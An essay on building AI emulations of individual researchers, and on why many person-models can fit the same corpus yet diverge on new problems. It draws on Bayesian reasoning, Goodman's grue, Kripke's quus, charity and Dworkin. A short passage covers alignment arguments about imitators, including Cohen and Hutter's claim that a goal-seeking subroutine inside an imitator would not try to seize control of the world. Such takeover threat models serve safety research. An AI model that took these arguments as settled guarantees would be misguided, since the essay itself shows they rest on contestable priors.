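# When many models of a person fit the same writings but disagree on new problems

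## How one body of writing can support several models of its author

An emulation of a researcher is an AI system that answers questions the way one particular researcher would. Its builder usually starts from a language model, a program trained to predict text, and adds what the researcher has written. The result is a *person-model*, a hypothesis or trained system that predicts what a particular person would write or do when given a problem. The *corpus* is all of the person's writing that the builder works from, and *fit* is how probable a person-model makes that corpus. Two person-models can fit the corpus equally well and still give opposite answers to a problem the person never wrote about. The builder then needs something other than the corpus to choose between them.

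### Why anyone wants a copy of a researcher

The demand comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that learning to build superintelligent AI safely may take a huge amount of research in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the same shortage at the AI company Anthropic, where they have far more promising research directions than people to work on them.

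A shortage of labour is not by itself a reason to copy a particular person. Wen and colleagues built AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents, which imitate no one in particular, outperform human researchers at this. In August 2026 Anthropic described a study of agents that try to train deception and sycophancy out of other models. It chose that task partly because public benchmarks can measure success.

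Emulation looks more attractive where no benchmark exists. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can evaluate almost only by thinking about it. Someone who can't check a piece of conceptual work has to judge it by its source. If a researcher has a record of good judgement, that record is a reason to trust her work, and it would also be a reason to trust the work of an accurate copy of her.

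In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth argues roughly that a system that learns to imitate a person builds a model that already contains the person's values, so nobody has to write them down. A faithful simulation, run faster as hardware improves, would give people "justified trust" in what amounts to a superhuman alignment researcher. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. Because training pushes towards good imitations, it pushes away from an imitator that would seize control and let everyone die, which would be an extremely poor imitation.

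Both arguments depend on the imitation staying good. Wyeth says that the model must keep acting like the person in new circumstances, and that this is hard. *Alignment proposal*, another plan that relies on imitation, concedes that models distilled this way do not yet generalise well enough *off-distribution*, that is, on problems that differ in kind from those the corpus covers. Some of the central problems in alignment are of this kind. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that an AI's safe motivations have to carry over from harmless situations to dangerous ones "on the first safety-critical try". A researcher's past papers are unlikely to cover many comparable cases.

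### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The easiest way to model a person is to put their writings in a language model's prompt. *DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) helps scientists find collaborators in other fields and rehearse a conversation before contacting them. It gives OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 a candidate's name, fields and the abstracts of all their publications, and the model replies as that researcher. The system samples from P(R | Q, C), the probability of a response R given a question Q and the context C, without changing the model's weights.

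Feng and colleagues also instruct the model to keep to the publication record and to acknowledge topics that fall outside it. This is a sensible but limited way to avoid off-distribution questions. In one of their case studies, an engineer with a robotic glove asked a simulated computer-vision professor how to handle noisy muscle-sensor data, then proposed adding a small camera, and the simulated professor supported the idea. A rehearsal like this is useful because it goes a little beyond what the professor has published, but the abstracts alone aren't enough to determine what she would say there.

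Retrieval suits a corpus too long to give a model in full. *MirrorMind* (2025) splits an author's papers into passages, indexes them by both meaning and exact wording, and retrieves the passages that best match each question. A language model also summarizes each period of the author's work, maps the author's concepts, and describes how the author usually reasons. The map and description go into the prompt before any question arrives. The project's benchmark of simulated scientists used 200 authors with 30 to 60 publications each.

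Fine-tuning trains a model further on the person's own text, which puts the person's habits in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than in its prompt. *Project MIRI as a service*, a post named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes collecting everything a person ever wrote, fine-tuning the smartest available model on it, and repeating the process when a better model comes out. The post promises an "incomplete but useful digital replica". One commenter suggested testing this by putting the same questions to the replica and the researcher and having the researcher rate the replica. The method isn't limited to researchers. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to mimic one individual's conversation, with extra tokens for timing and rhythm.

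Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, write the modeling target as P(response | stimulus, cognitive model). The builder never observes the cognitive model, so has to approximate it with abstracts, retrieved passages or adjusted weights. When Zhang and colleagues had language models continue recent novels in their authors' manner, the models copied linguistic style better than narrative structure. Style is evidently easier to copy than structure, and copying it is weak evidence that a person-model would make the author's choices.

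### Forty papers and three rules

Take an invented researcher with 40 papers. Every one tests a claim by experiment, and every one concerns a problem where experiments were cheap and a failure could be repeated safely. Here are three hypotheses about her:

- H1: she trusts experiment over argument.
- H2: she uses the cheapest method that is convincing.
- H3: she experiments only where failure can be repeated safely.

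H1, H2 and H3 all predict forty experimental papers. Now suppose she has to work out whether an AI system that has behaved well in testing can safely take over something it has never controlled before. A realistic trial would be very expensive, the failure she worries about can happen only once, and a careful argument could convince people. H1 predicts that she will experiment. H2 and H3 predict that she will argue, H2 because argument is cheaper and H3 because there is no second attempt.

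| Problem | H1 | H2 | H3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap experiments, repeatable failure (all 40 papers) | experiment | experiment | experiment |
| Costly experiments, repeatable failure | experiment | argue | experiment |
| Cheap experiments, one-time failure | experiment | experiment | argue |
| Costly experiments, one-time failure (the new problem) | experiment | argue | argue |

Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief a reader should have in each hypothesis after reading the corpus, D. For H1 it is:

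P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / ( P(D | H1) × P(H1) + P(D | H2) × P(H2) + P(D | H3) × P(H3) )

P(H1) is the *prior*, the probability the reader gave H1 before seeing any papers. P(D | H1) is the fit. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after seeing them. If the three hypotheses fit equally, all three fits are the same number L, and the rule becomes

P(H1 | D) = L × P(H1) / ( L × (P(H1) + P(H2) + P(H3)) ) = P(H1)

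because L cancels and the priors add up to 1. The posterior is just the prior again.

Suppose Reader A starts with probabilities of 0.6 for H1, 0.3 for H2 and 0.1 for H3, while Reader B starts with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Both read the same forty papers, which fit all three hypotheses equally well, so their probabilities don't change. Only H1 predicts an experiment on the new problem, so Reader A gives "experiment" a probability of 0.6 and Reader B gives it 0.2. Reader A therefore expects her to run an experiment and Reader B expects her not to, though neither has misread the papers.

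Even thousands more papers of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one multiplies all three fits by the same factor, and the factor cancels. More data can outweigh the prior only if they are more probable under some hypotheses than under others.

A different kind of paper can change these probabilities. Suppose she once ran an experiment, on a problem with repeatable failures, when an argument would have taken less work and convinced everyone. If we read H2 strictly, this rules it out. Reader A's probability of "experiment" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and Reader B's to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The two readers still disagree widely because H1 and H3 both remain, and only a problem with a one-time failure can distinguish them.

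Exactly equal fit is an idealisation, and small departures from it add up over many papers. If H1 made each paper just 5 per cent more probable than the other two did, forty papers would favour it by a factor of about seven, and Reader B's probability for H1 would rise from 0.2 to 0.64. This shift helps with the new problem only if it comes from hints about her methods, such as a remark in a discussion section that no argument would have satisfied her. A 5 per cent edge from a better guess at her punctuation would move the posterior just as far without helping with the new problem.

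Reader A's 0.6 reflects ignorance about which rule she follows, and the right evidence could remove that ignorance. The correct figure would also be 0.6 if she would experiment on six such occasions in ten and argue on the other four, but it would then reflect variation in her own behavior, which no further evidence about her rule could remove.

### Where a language model keeps its prior

A language model has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing the data. Nobody enters probabilities such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into a language model.

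The source of the bias depends on how the model is built. With abstracts in a prompt, it comes mostly from the model's earlier training on other people's text. Retrieval adds bias from the search step. A question about testing an AI system will pull up the invented researcher's closest passages, all of which describe cheap experiments. In a system like *MirrorMind*, a summary describing her as someone who "prefers empirical tests" could even put H1 into the prompt, so that anyone who later asks about the one-time failure gets H1's answer with no sign that H3 was an alternative. With fine-tuning, the bias comes from the training procedure, which arrives at one of many settings of the weights that reproduce the corpus about equally well.

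Simplicity is a common candidate for a principled bias. Cohen and Hutter use it to answer the worry that an imitator might contain a goal-seeking subroutine, which would try to take over the outside world in order to make better predictions. Such a subroutine could model its actions as affecting only the computation it runs in, or as affecting the world outside it. Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Cohen and Hutter argue that the subroutine would adopt the first model because it is much simpler, and so would never consider acting on the outside world. They may well be right, but their argument needs a preference between hypotheses that fit the past equally well, and past behaviour can't provide one. For the invented researcher, simplicity seems to favour H1, the shortest rule to state, but a rule's length depends on the vocabulary used to state it. This is the difficulty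 behind Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction.

### What published writing leaves out

A corpus of papers is a worse record of a person than its size suggests, partly because people rarely publish the projects they decided against. Suppose the invented researcher had looked at ten problems over the years and dropped each one because a failure could not be repeated. That would be strong evidence for H3, but none of it would be in her corpus.

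Papers are also polished by peer discussion, revision and the conventions of a discipline. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which builds a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers, acknowledges that for these reasons papers are not "raw cognitive streams". In the example, perhaps she ran forty experiments because reviewers in her field reject papers without them. This fourth hypothesis fits as well as the other three, but it doesn't predict what she would do if she had no reviewers to satisfy.

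Co-authored papers also contain other people's ideas. Gu and colleagues kept only papers on which the researcher was first author, since the first author typically contributes most of the ideas. This helps, but a supervisor may still have chosen the method. In fields where senior researchers are listed last, the filter also excludes much of their later work.

Above all, papers report results and say little about how the author reached them. In the part of the benchmark that human experts annotated, the average introduction was about 615 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 88 of those gave the motivation. With about 19 papers per researcher, that is roughly 1,700 tokens of stated motivation each, or a couple of pages. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* notes that years of thought can go into a ten-page paper, and proposes collecting the edit histories of shared documents,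 screen recordings and conversations between researchers instead.

Such records could be far more informative per page than her papers. A deleted paragraph in which she proposes a trial, with a note beside it that nobody could undo a failure, would do more to distinguish H3 from H1 than another forty papers. But the records would still come from the same working life, so if she has never faced or discussed a failure that could happen only once, even a complete recording of everything she did at her desk would not distinguish H1 from H3.

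## Philosophical arguments about which pattern to extend

### Goodman's emeralds

In the eighteenth century, David Hume claimed that nothing in past experience proves that the future will resemble it, and that people expect the resemblance out of habit. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted this and raised a further problem, which he called the new riddle of induction. People form habits of expectation about some regularities and ignore others, and Goodman wanted to know what distinguishes the two kinds. For example, if one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect that the next man is.

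His example uses an invented colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examines today is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that stays in the ground until after t.

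Every emerald examined so far has been green and, because it was examined before t, also grue. So the same emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two generalisations disagree about the first emerald dug up after t. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people may properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. Almost everyone agrees that green is projectible and grue isn't, and the riddle is to explain why.

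One objection is that grue is a contrived word, because its definition contains a date and an "or". Goodman replied that whether a word's definition needs these depends on which words you start with.

| Stone | In our words | In the other words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone examines it before t | green | grue |
| Someone examines it before t | blue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before t | green | bleen |
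| Nobody examines it before t | blue | grue |

A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen can use the same table to define our words. For that speaker, a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. This definition of green refers to a date, just as our definition of grue does.

Richard Swinburne made a better objection, which is that you need to know the date to tell whether a stone is grue but not to tell whether it is green. This concerns what an observer has to know, so swapping the definitions doesn't answer it. But the objection doesn't explain why emeralds should conform to the predicates that people find easy to apply.

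### A rigorous researcher, or a rigissive one

The same construction works on people. Suppose a researcher's corpus ends at date t, and she is rigorous on every topic in it, meaning that she rejects claims that lack strong evidence. She is *rigissive* if she is rigorous on topics she wrote about before t and permissive on all others, and *permorous* if it is the other way round. Every page of the corpus fits "she is rigissive" as well as "she is rigorous". The symmetry carries over too, since being rigorous means being rigissive on the topics she wrote about before t and permorous on the rest.

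With emeralds, one can wait until t and look. A living researcher can likewise settle the matter by answering a question on a new topic, although a version of "rigissive" with a later date will still fit her answer. She can't answer if she is dead, and she won't be asked if the model is meant to spare her the work.

Grue is also easier to dismiss than "rigissive", because nobody has found a kind of stone whose colour depends on when someone first examines it. People are less uniform. They can tighten their standards after an embarrassing retraction or relax them after getting tenure. Without the date, "rigissive" means "rigorous in her own field and permissive outside it", which is an ordinary description of many eminent people, such as a careful chemist who is credulous about diets.

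A proposed reason for preferring one predicate therefore has to exclude "rigissive" and also choose between "rigorous everywhere" and "rigorous in her own field". Most of the philosophical literature is about problems like the first, but someone building a model of a person mostly needs help with the second.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. When two predicates fit the evidence but make conflicting predictions, he recommended the one with the better record of actual use. People have long used "green" in predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in one outside philosophy. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, treats this as a weak form of justification. On this reading, some past projections happened to succeed, and their predicates stuck in the language.

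Critics reply that the record might be an accident. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, those words would now be the entrenched ones. A defender of Goodman can fairly answer that green has earned its record, because dates like t have already passed. Anyone who had projected a version of grue with its date set at 1900 would have expected blue emeralds in 1901 and been wrong. But concluding that versions of grue with future dates will also fail requires projecting a pattern again, and the failures so far fit "all versions fail" and "only versions whose dates have already passed fail" equally well.

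For a person, the entrenched predicates are common words for people's traits, such as "rigorous", "cautious" or "contrarian". Entrenchment excludes "rigissive", which has no history of use. It also favours "rigorous everywhere", because people say that someone is rigorous far more often than they say in which fields. This is a doubtful reason to believe that the person is rigorous everywhere, because people seldom check whether a trait they have noticed in a colleague carries over to unfamiliar problems. A trait word can therefore stay in use for centuries without a good record of predicting how people handle such problems.

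A language model probably inherits something like Goodman's answer without anyone choosing it, because its training text contains "rigorous" often and "rigissive" never. This should protect a person-model from bizarre extrapolations. It may also push the model towards types that writers find easy to name, so that a researcher with an unusual mixture of habits is modelled as a standard empiricist.

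### Similarity, for people and for neural networks

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced the preference for green over grue to an "innate flair" for grouping things into kinds. Everyone sees two green emeralds as more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. Quine suggested that natural selection tuned this sense of similarity, because animals that grouped things in ways that led to good predictions had more descendants.

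We can't tell from a sense of overall similarity which respect matters. A yellow pepper may look more like a red pepper than an orange does, because of its shape, even though the orange is closer to red. The same difficulty arises when someone asks whether a new problem resembles those in a researcher's corpus. A proposal to test an AI system may resemble her old papers in subject and vocabulary but differ in its stakes. The builder needs similarity in whatever respect governs the researcher's choices, but nobody yet knows which respect that is.

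One could argue that Quine's defence works better for people than for stones, since predicting other people mattered greatly to our ancestors. They had a lot of practice at guessing whether a neighbour would share food or keep a promise, but none at guessing what a scientist would accept as evidence in a field that didn't yet exist.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, raises a different worry, that predicates people never notice may also project. Quine's pragmatic defence gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but it doesn't rule this out. Neural networks that classify images seem to have found some of these predicates. In a well-known case, a change invisible to humans made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Buckner reviews experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that make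 it hard to believe the usual explanation, that such networks had memorised noise in their training images. Networks that they trained only on altered images classified new natural images well. When they removed the features that humans can't see from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images, so those features had carried real information.

Buckner warns that some of these features may still be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph, and that researchers need a theory to tell which. The lesson for person-models is more limited, since the evidence comes from image classifiers. But Quine's reason for trusting a sense of similarity was its evolutionary history, and a neural network's sense of similarity has no such history. A model might predict a researcher's papers perfectly well while grouping them by some trace of house style or of a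 co-author's phrasing, and then treat a new problem as familiar or strange on that basis.

### Natural properties

David Lewis looked for the difference in the world rather than in the people who describe it. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* recounts that he once believed set theory, applied to possible things, was all the theory of properties anyone could need. On that view, any collection of things makes up a property, however arbitrary the collection, so grue is as good a property as green. From 1983 he held that a few properties are perfectly natural, and that things that share them really do resemble each other. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, he thought fundamental physics was the best guide to which properties these are. Other properties are more or less natural depending, roughly, on how easily they can be defined from the perfectly natural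 ones. For example, being a tiger is more natural than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance.

This excludes grue, if one accepts the metaphysics. It helps much less in choosing between models of a researcher. A definition of rigour in terms of mass and charge would be too long for anyone to write, and a clause restricting it to her field would add almost nothing to its length, so "rigorous everywhere" and "rigorous in her own field" are about equally unnatural.

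A friend of natural properties could give up on physics and look for joints in her psychology. Perhaps she is rigorous because she habitually checks everything she reads, in which case her rigour should travel with her. Perhaps she is rigorous because she has spent twenty years learning where the errors hide in one kind of experiment, in which case it shouldn't. On this view the right predicate to extend is the one that matches the cause of her behaviour. That seems to me—

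as it would to most people who have had to hire someone—sound advice, but it calls for evidence about causes, and a corpus in which both causes would produce the same papers doesn't contain any.

Strasser (2026), in *What a Theory of Induction Could Be*, makes a more modest assumption, roughly that the universe is governed by chancy laws that stay the same over time, and proves that some reasonable inductive inferences follow. But people can change even if the laws of nature don't. A researcher can become permissive one year because of what happened to her that year. The pattern "rigorous in her own field" also doesn't mention a date. Strasser doesn't offer the theory as a working method, and says that it underpins human reasoning through evolution but doesn't guide individual scientists.

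### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, modeled Quine's notion of similarity geometrically. In his theory, people represent things as points in a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. The closer two points are, the more similar the things they represent. A natural property is a *convex* region, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

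Hue can be measured in degrees, with green at 120 and blue at 240, and time can be added as a second dimension. A green stone ten years before t is grue, and so is a blue stone ten years after t. The point halfway between them is a blue-green stone at t, with a hue of 180, which isn't grue. Grue is therefore not convex, since a point between two grue points can fall outside it, whereas green is convex. Scholz notes that Gärdenfors treats convexity only as a necessary condition for a natural property. "Not black" is also a convex region of colour space, but it doesn't feel like a natural property.

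For the researcher, the two dimensions can be a topic's distance from her own field and the strength of the evidence for a claim, rated from 0 to 10. Each rule about her defines a region containing the claims she would accept under that rule. All her papers are on topics at distance 0, where she accepts claims with evidence rated 7 or higher.

- Uniform: she requires 7 at every distance.
- Switch: she requires 7 up to distance 3, and only 2 beyond it.
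- Taper: she requires 7 minus the distance.

All three rules fit the corpus equally well. Switch fails the convexity test because it accepts claims at distance 0 with evidence of 7 and at distance 4 with evidence of 2, but rejects the claim halfway between them, at distance 2 with evidence of 4.5. Uniform and Taper both pass, because the claims each one accepts all lie on one side of a straight line. Taper and Switch both accept a claim at distance 4 with evidence of 3, while Uniform rejects it. The convexity test therefore rules out Switch, which changes abruptly, but leaves Taper, which changes gradually and gives the same answer on this claim. The three rules for the invented researcher with forty experimental papers pass in much the same way.

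Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, adds simplicity to convexity. Simplicity alone fails because a change of notation can reduce any theory, even an absurd one, to a single law. For example, a theory with two laws, A = 0 and B = 0, can be rewritten as Ξ = 0, where Ξ = A² + B², because Ξ is zero exactly when A and B both are.

Scorzato rules out the trick by appealing to what people can measure. He postulates that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex set of possible errors around it. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 degrees, but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Every theory must include a list of quantities that its user takes to be directly measurable, and two formulations count as equivalent only if they preserve the precision of measurements as well as the logic. The complexity of a theory is then the length of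 its shortest equivalent formulation. Ξ generally can't be on the list, because its errors may not form a convex set.

This deals with "rigissive" rather well. Suppose readers score an answer of hers at 8 ± 1 for strictness but can't agree whether she had written about its topic before. A scale of rigissiveness gives strict answers on new topics a low score, so the answer's score is either 8 ± 1 or 2 ± 1, depending on whether the topic is new. Rigissiveness therefore isn't directly measurable, and its longer definition counts against a theory that uses it.

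It also seems to favour Uniform over Taper, since "7" is shorter than "7 minus the distance", but that depends on which quantities are listed as measurable. Let s be the strength of the evidence plus the distance of the topic. Adding two quantities with convex errors gives another quantity with convex errors, so s satisfies the postulate. In terms of s, Taper is the constant rule "s is at least 7", and Uniform becomes "s is at least 7 plus the distance". Teachers make a similar combined judgement without arithmetic when they mark a beginner's essay more generously than an expert's, so s is no odder a thing to measure. Scorzato says that there is much freedom in choosing the list and that the postulate is a minimal requirement. There are theorems about whether a formal measure of simplicity can remove this freedom.

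### Whether usefulness is enough

Scholz objects to all the cognitive accounts. Gärdenfors describes which concepts people find natural and observes that these concepts work, but Goodman's riddle is about what entitles people to rely on them. Saying that they work is an appeal to success, which Hume and Goodman had already made. Scholz thinks a better answer has to explain the success, and that this requires kinds that exist independently of anyone's mind.

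Scorzato thinks that this asks for too much. Requiring a solution to make future success likely brings back Hume's problem, which nobody expects to solve. He also rejects a list of the choices scientists have made, since a list is useless for a new case. He wants a concise general rule that recovers the choices on which scientists broadly agree. He admits that the same riddle arises again in deciding what counts as a concise general rule.

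In their dispute about scientific theories, Scorzato's demand looks more reasonable. But a person-model is in a worse position than a scientific theory under either standard. Scientists broadly agree on which theories of mineralogy are acceptable, so they can check a proposed rule against that agreement. No such agreement exists about which of several models of one researcher is acceptable on problems she never worked on. A builder cannot choose between the rival models by usefulness either, because they have all been equally useful on everything in the corpus.

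The missing record of success might come from other people. Many researchers have changed fields, and someone could check whether Uniform or Taper would have predicted their standards afterwards. If most stayed strict, that would be a reason to favour Uniform for her. Because this evidence would come from researchers in general, it would count for less the more unusual she was.

### Plus and quus

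Another difficulty is that entrenchment relies on people having projected green in the past, but their use of the word "green" fits both predicates, because every emerald they called "green" before t was also grue. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that Goodman's solution faces a predicament like one Saul Kripke made famous.

Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Some such number always exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* notes, because people are finite and numbers aren't. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

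x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, the answer that fits what you meant in the past is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and you never gave yourself an instruction about 68 + 57 in particular. In a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples". Replying that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "count".

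Kripke's problem resembles Goodman's riddle, with numbers in place of emeralds, but the question is different. Goodman assumed that the next emerald has a colour and asked what justifies predicting it. Kripke's sceptic lets you know everything about your past behaviour and your own mind, then asks which of those facts makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. If none of them does, there was no right answer to predict.

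Suppose the researcher once wrote that she never accepts a result until somebody has tried to break it, and every attempt she ever described was an experiment. Now the only available attempt is a long and hostile argument on paper. She might say at once that this counts as trying to break the result, or that it doesn't. But perhaps she never meant anything that settles the matter. If so, a model's probability of one half for each answer would reflect neither variation in her behaviour nor uncertainty about her rule, because she would have no rule that decides this case.

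Lewis answered the arithmetical case by arguing that adding is more natural than quadding, because someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large. That may well settle the choice between plus and quus, but it doesn't help with the hostile argument, because both readings of "tried to break it" are natural.

### What she would have answered

The most popular reply to Kripke is that the missing fact is a disposition. You meant plus because, if someone had asked you for 68 + 57, you would have said 125. This reply suits a person-model well, because a builder who only wants a prediction can say that the right answer is whatever the person would have written, without settling what she meant by "break".

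The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists Kripke's objections as finitude, systematic error and the normative character of meaning. The finitude objection is that addition has an answer even for numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them, but you have no disposition to give that answer. One can appeal to what you would do with a longer life and a bigger brain, but nobody knows what that would be, and you might lose interest in arithmetic.

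This hardly matters for ordinary problems, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to run a copy of a researcher for the equivalent of many lifetimes. There is a reasonably definite answer to what she would conclude after a week on a problem, but what she would conclude after a thousand years depends on who she talks to, what she is allowed to forget and whether she stays sane. Different conditions give different answers, and her actual dispositions don't determine which conditions to choose.

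The more serious objection for a builder is that people's dispositions include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry would work out 68 + 57 by adding 8 and 7, writing down the 5, then adding 6 and 5 and writing 11 in front of it, to get 115. If her dispositions fix what she means, then 115 is correct for the function she means, and she has made no mistake. Most people would say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but they then need some way of knowing what she means that doesn't come from her dispositions alone.

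So the builder has to choose whether to model what she would write, which is 115, or what she would endorse by her own standards, which is 125. Only someone who already knows her standards can build the second model, because they have to tell which of her habits depart from those standards. This is a case of the normative objection's more general distinction between what she will answer and what she ought to answer, given what she means. If people want a copy of a researcher because of her good judgement, they presumably want the forgotten carries fixed.

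Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what she means. Under his "sceptical solution", people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with those of her community. If this were applied to the researcher, her colleagues would decide which answers continue her pattern. That is workable where they agree, but least helpful on questions where she thought they were all wrong.

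### Charity

Donald Davidson asked how you could understand a stranger whose language you don't know. If she points at a rabbit and says something, she may be saying correctly that it is a rabbit or mistakenly that it is a bird. Her behaviour fits both interpretations, because a change in what you take her words to mean can always make up for a change in what you take her to believe. Under Davidson's principle of charity, you choose the interpretation on which she is mostly consistent and, by your own standards, mostly right. He considered this a requirement rather than a courtesy, because he thought nobody could interpret anyone without it.

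Lewis's version began as a response to Davidson, as Stalnaker recounts in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Lewis supposed that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. The physical facts about Karl's inputs and outputs fit quite different assignments, so Lewis added principles of charity. The interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs that someone with his evidence and training ought to have. This allows more room for honest error than Davidson's version, since a person with misleading evidence ought to have some false beliefs. *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* quotes Lewis's remark that charity imputes "a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue". It also mentions a principle that rules out a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Naturalness has a different role here than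 it did for emeralds, because the interpreter assumes that Karl himself thinks in natural terms.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later complained that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". His version would be right if Karl were the only one of his kind, but since he isn't, the interpreter can ask what a given state typically does in creatures like him. A builder who starts from a language model does something loosely similar, because the model has learned from millions of other people which characteristics usually occur together. Drawing on other people gives the interpreter far more evidence, and it makes the resulting interpretation of Karl more typical.

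Charity works as a prior. Suppose that in one paper the researcher accepted a weak result from the laboratory where she trained. A charitable hypothesis is that she applies one standard to everyone but mistakenly accepts weak results 5 per cent of the time. An uncharitable one is that she accepts weak results from her old laboratory 95 per cent of the time and is otherwise the same. The lenient paper is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as probable on the uncharitable hypothesis. If the interpreter began by favouring the charitable hypothesis at 50 to 1, the odds fall to 50 to 19, which still gives it a probability of about 72 per cent. A second lenient paper of the same kind reduces that to about 12 per cent, and a third to less than 1 per cent.

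So a charitable reader can still learn from the evidence. Two or three papers that count against a fairly strong charitable prior are enough to override it. But there are no such papers on problems unlike any in the corpus, so the prior goes untested there.

There is a decent case that charitable interpretation recovers the author's views rather than improving on them. Published researchers have gone through a long selection for competence, so an interpreter who expects good sense from one will usually be right, even without Davidson's argument. But the interpreter decides what counts as good sense. Two interpreters who disagree about how to test dangerous systems can each read the same forty papers charitably and conclude that the author shares their own view. A particular researcher is often worth copying because she is right where most people are wrong, and a charitable interpreter who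 shares the common view will dismiss those passages as slips. Lewis's version is safer than Davidson's because it refers to the author's evidence, though the interpreter still decides what the evidence supports.

A rough way to check whether the interpreter's own views are shaping the model of a person is to count how often the model's answers differ from the interpreter's on new problems where the interpreter has a firm opinion. If they never differ, the model's answers probably come from the interpreter's views.

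### Fit and justification in hard cases

Judges have to extend a record to new problems as part of their job. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a young man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no provision about murderers. The court refused him the inheritance, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

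The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of interpretation on hard cases like this one. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argues that a judge's interpretation of the law has to fit the past decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them, though it may set a few aside as mistakes. If more than one interpretation fits, the judge should choose the one that gives the past decisions the best moral justification. Dworkin compares this to writing a novel in which each chapter has a different author, and each author has to continue the story so as to make it as good as it can be.

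Dworkin's second test therefore applies when the fit is equal, and it can reach conclusions that the earlier criteria can't. "Courts enforce valid wills" and "courts enforce valid wills unless the heir murdered to inherit" may fit every earlier decision equally well. The second is a little like grue, because it has an extra clause about a case that hadn't come up. Entrenchment and simplicity both favour the first, but most people prefer the second because there is a good reason for the exception. Similarly, a Dworkinian reader of the forty experimental papers would probably conclude that the researcher experiments only where a failure can be repeated safely, since that is the more defensible policy.

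But Dworkin was explaining how judges should interpret the law, not how to predict a person. He denied that judges should guess what dead legislators would have said, and he had a reason to want the law in its best light, since the state uses force to back it. Neither point applies to predicting a researcher. Despite Kripke's skepticism about rule-following, there is usually a fact about what she would do with a new problem, and it need not be admirable. She may have run forty experiments because she likes running them, and she may be willing to run another whose effects can't be reversed.

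The reason for trusting a copy was the researcher's record, which reflects her as she was. If an interpreter thinks that unrepeatable trials are reckless and therefore has her argue instead, the answer may be right, but it rests on the interpreter's judgement, not on her forty papers. Somebody who only wants good research might not mind, since an improved version of her could be more useful than she is.

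## Theorems on what behaviour reveals about values and methods

A copy of the researcher that corrected her slips would need to tell a slip from a choice she meant. The obvious evidence is her behaviour, and there are theorems about how much behaviour can reveal. Most divide behaviour into a *reward*, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is how she turns wants into choices.

### Four explanations of a wrong sum

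Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the division as an equation:

policy = planner(reward)

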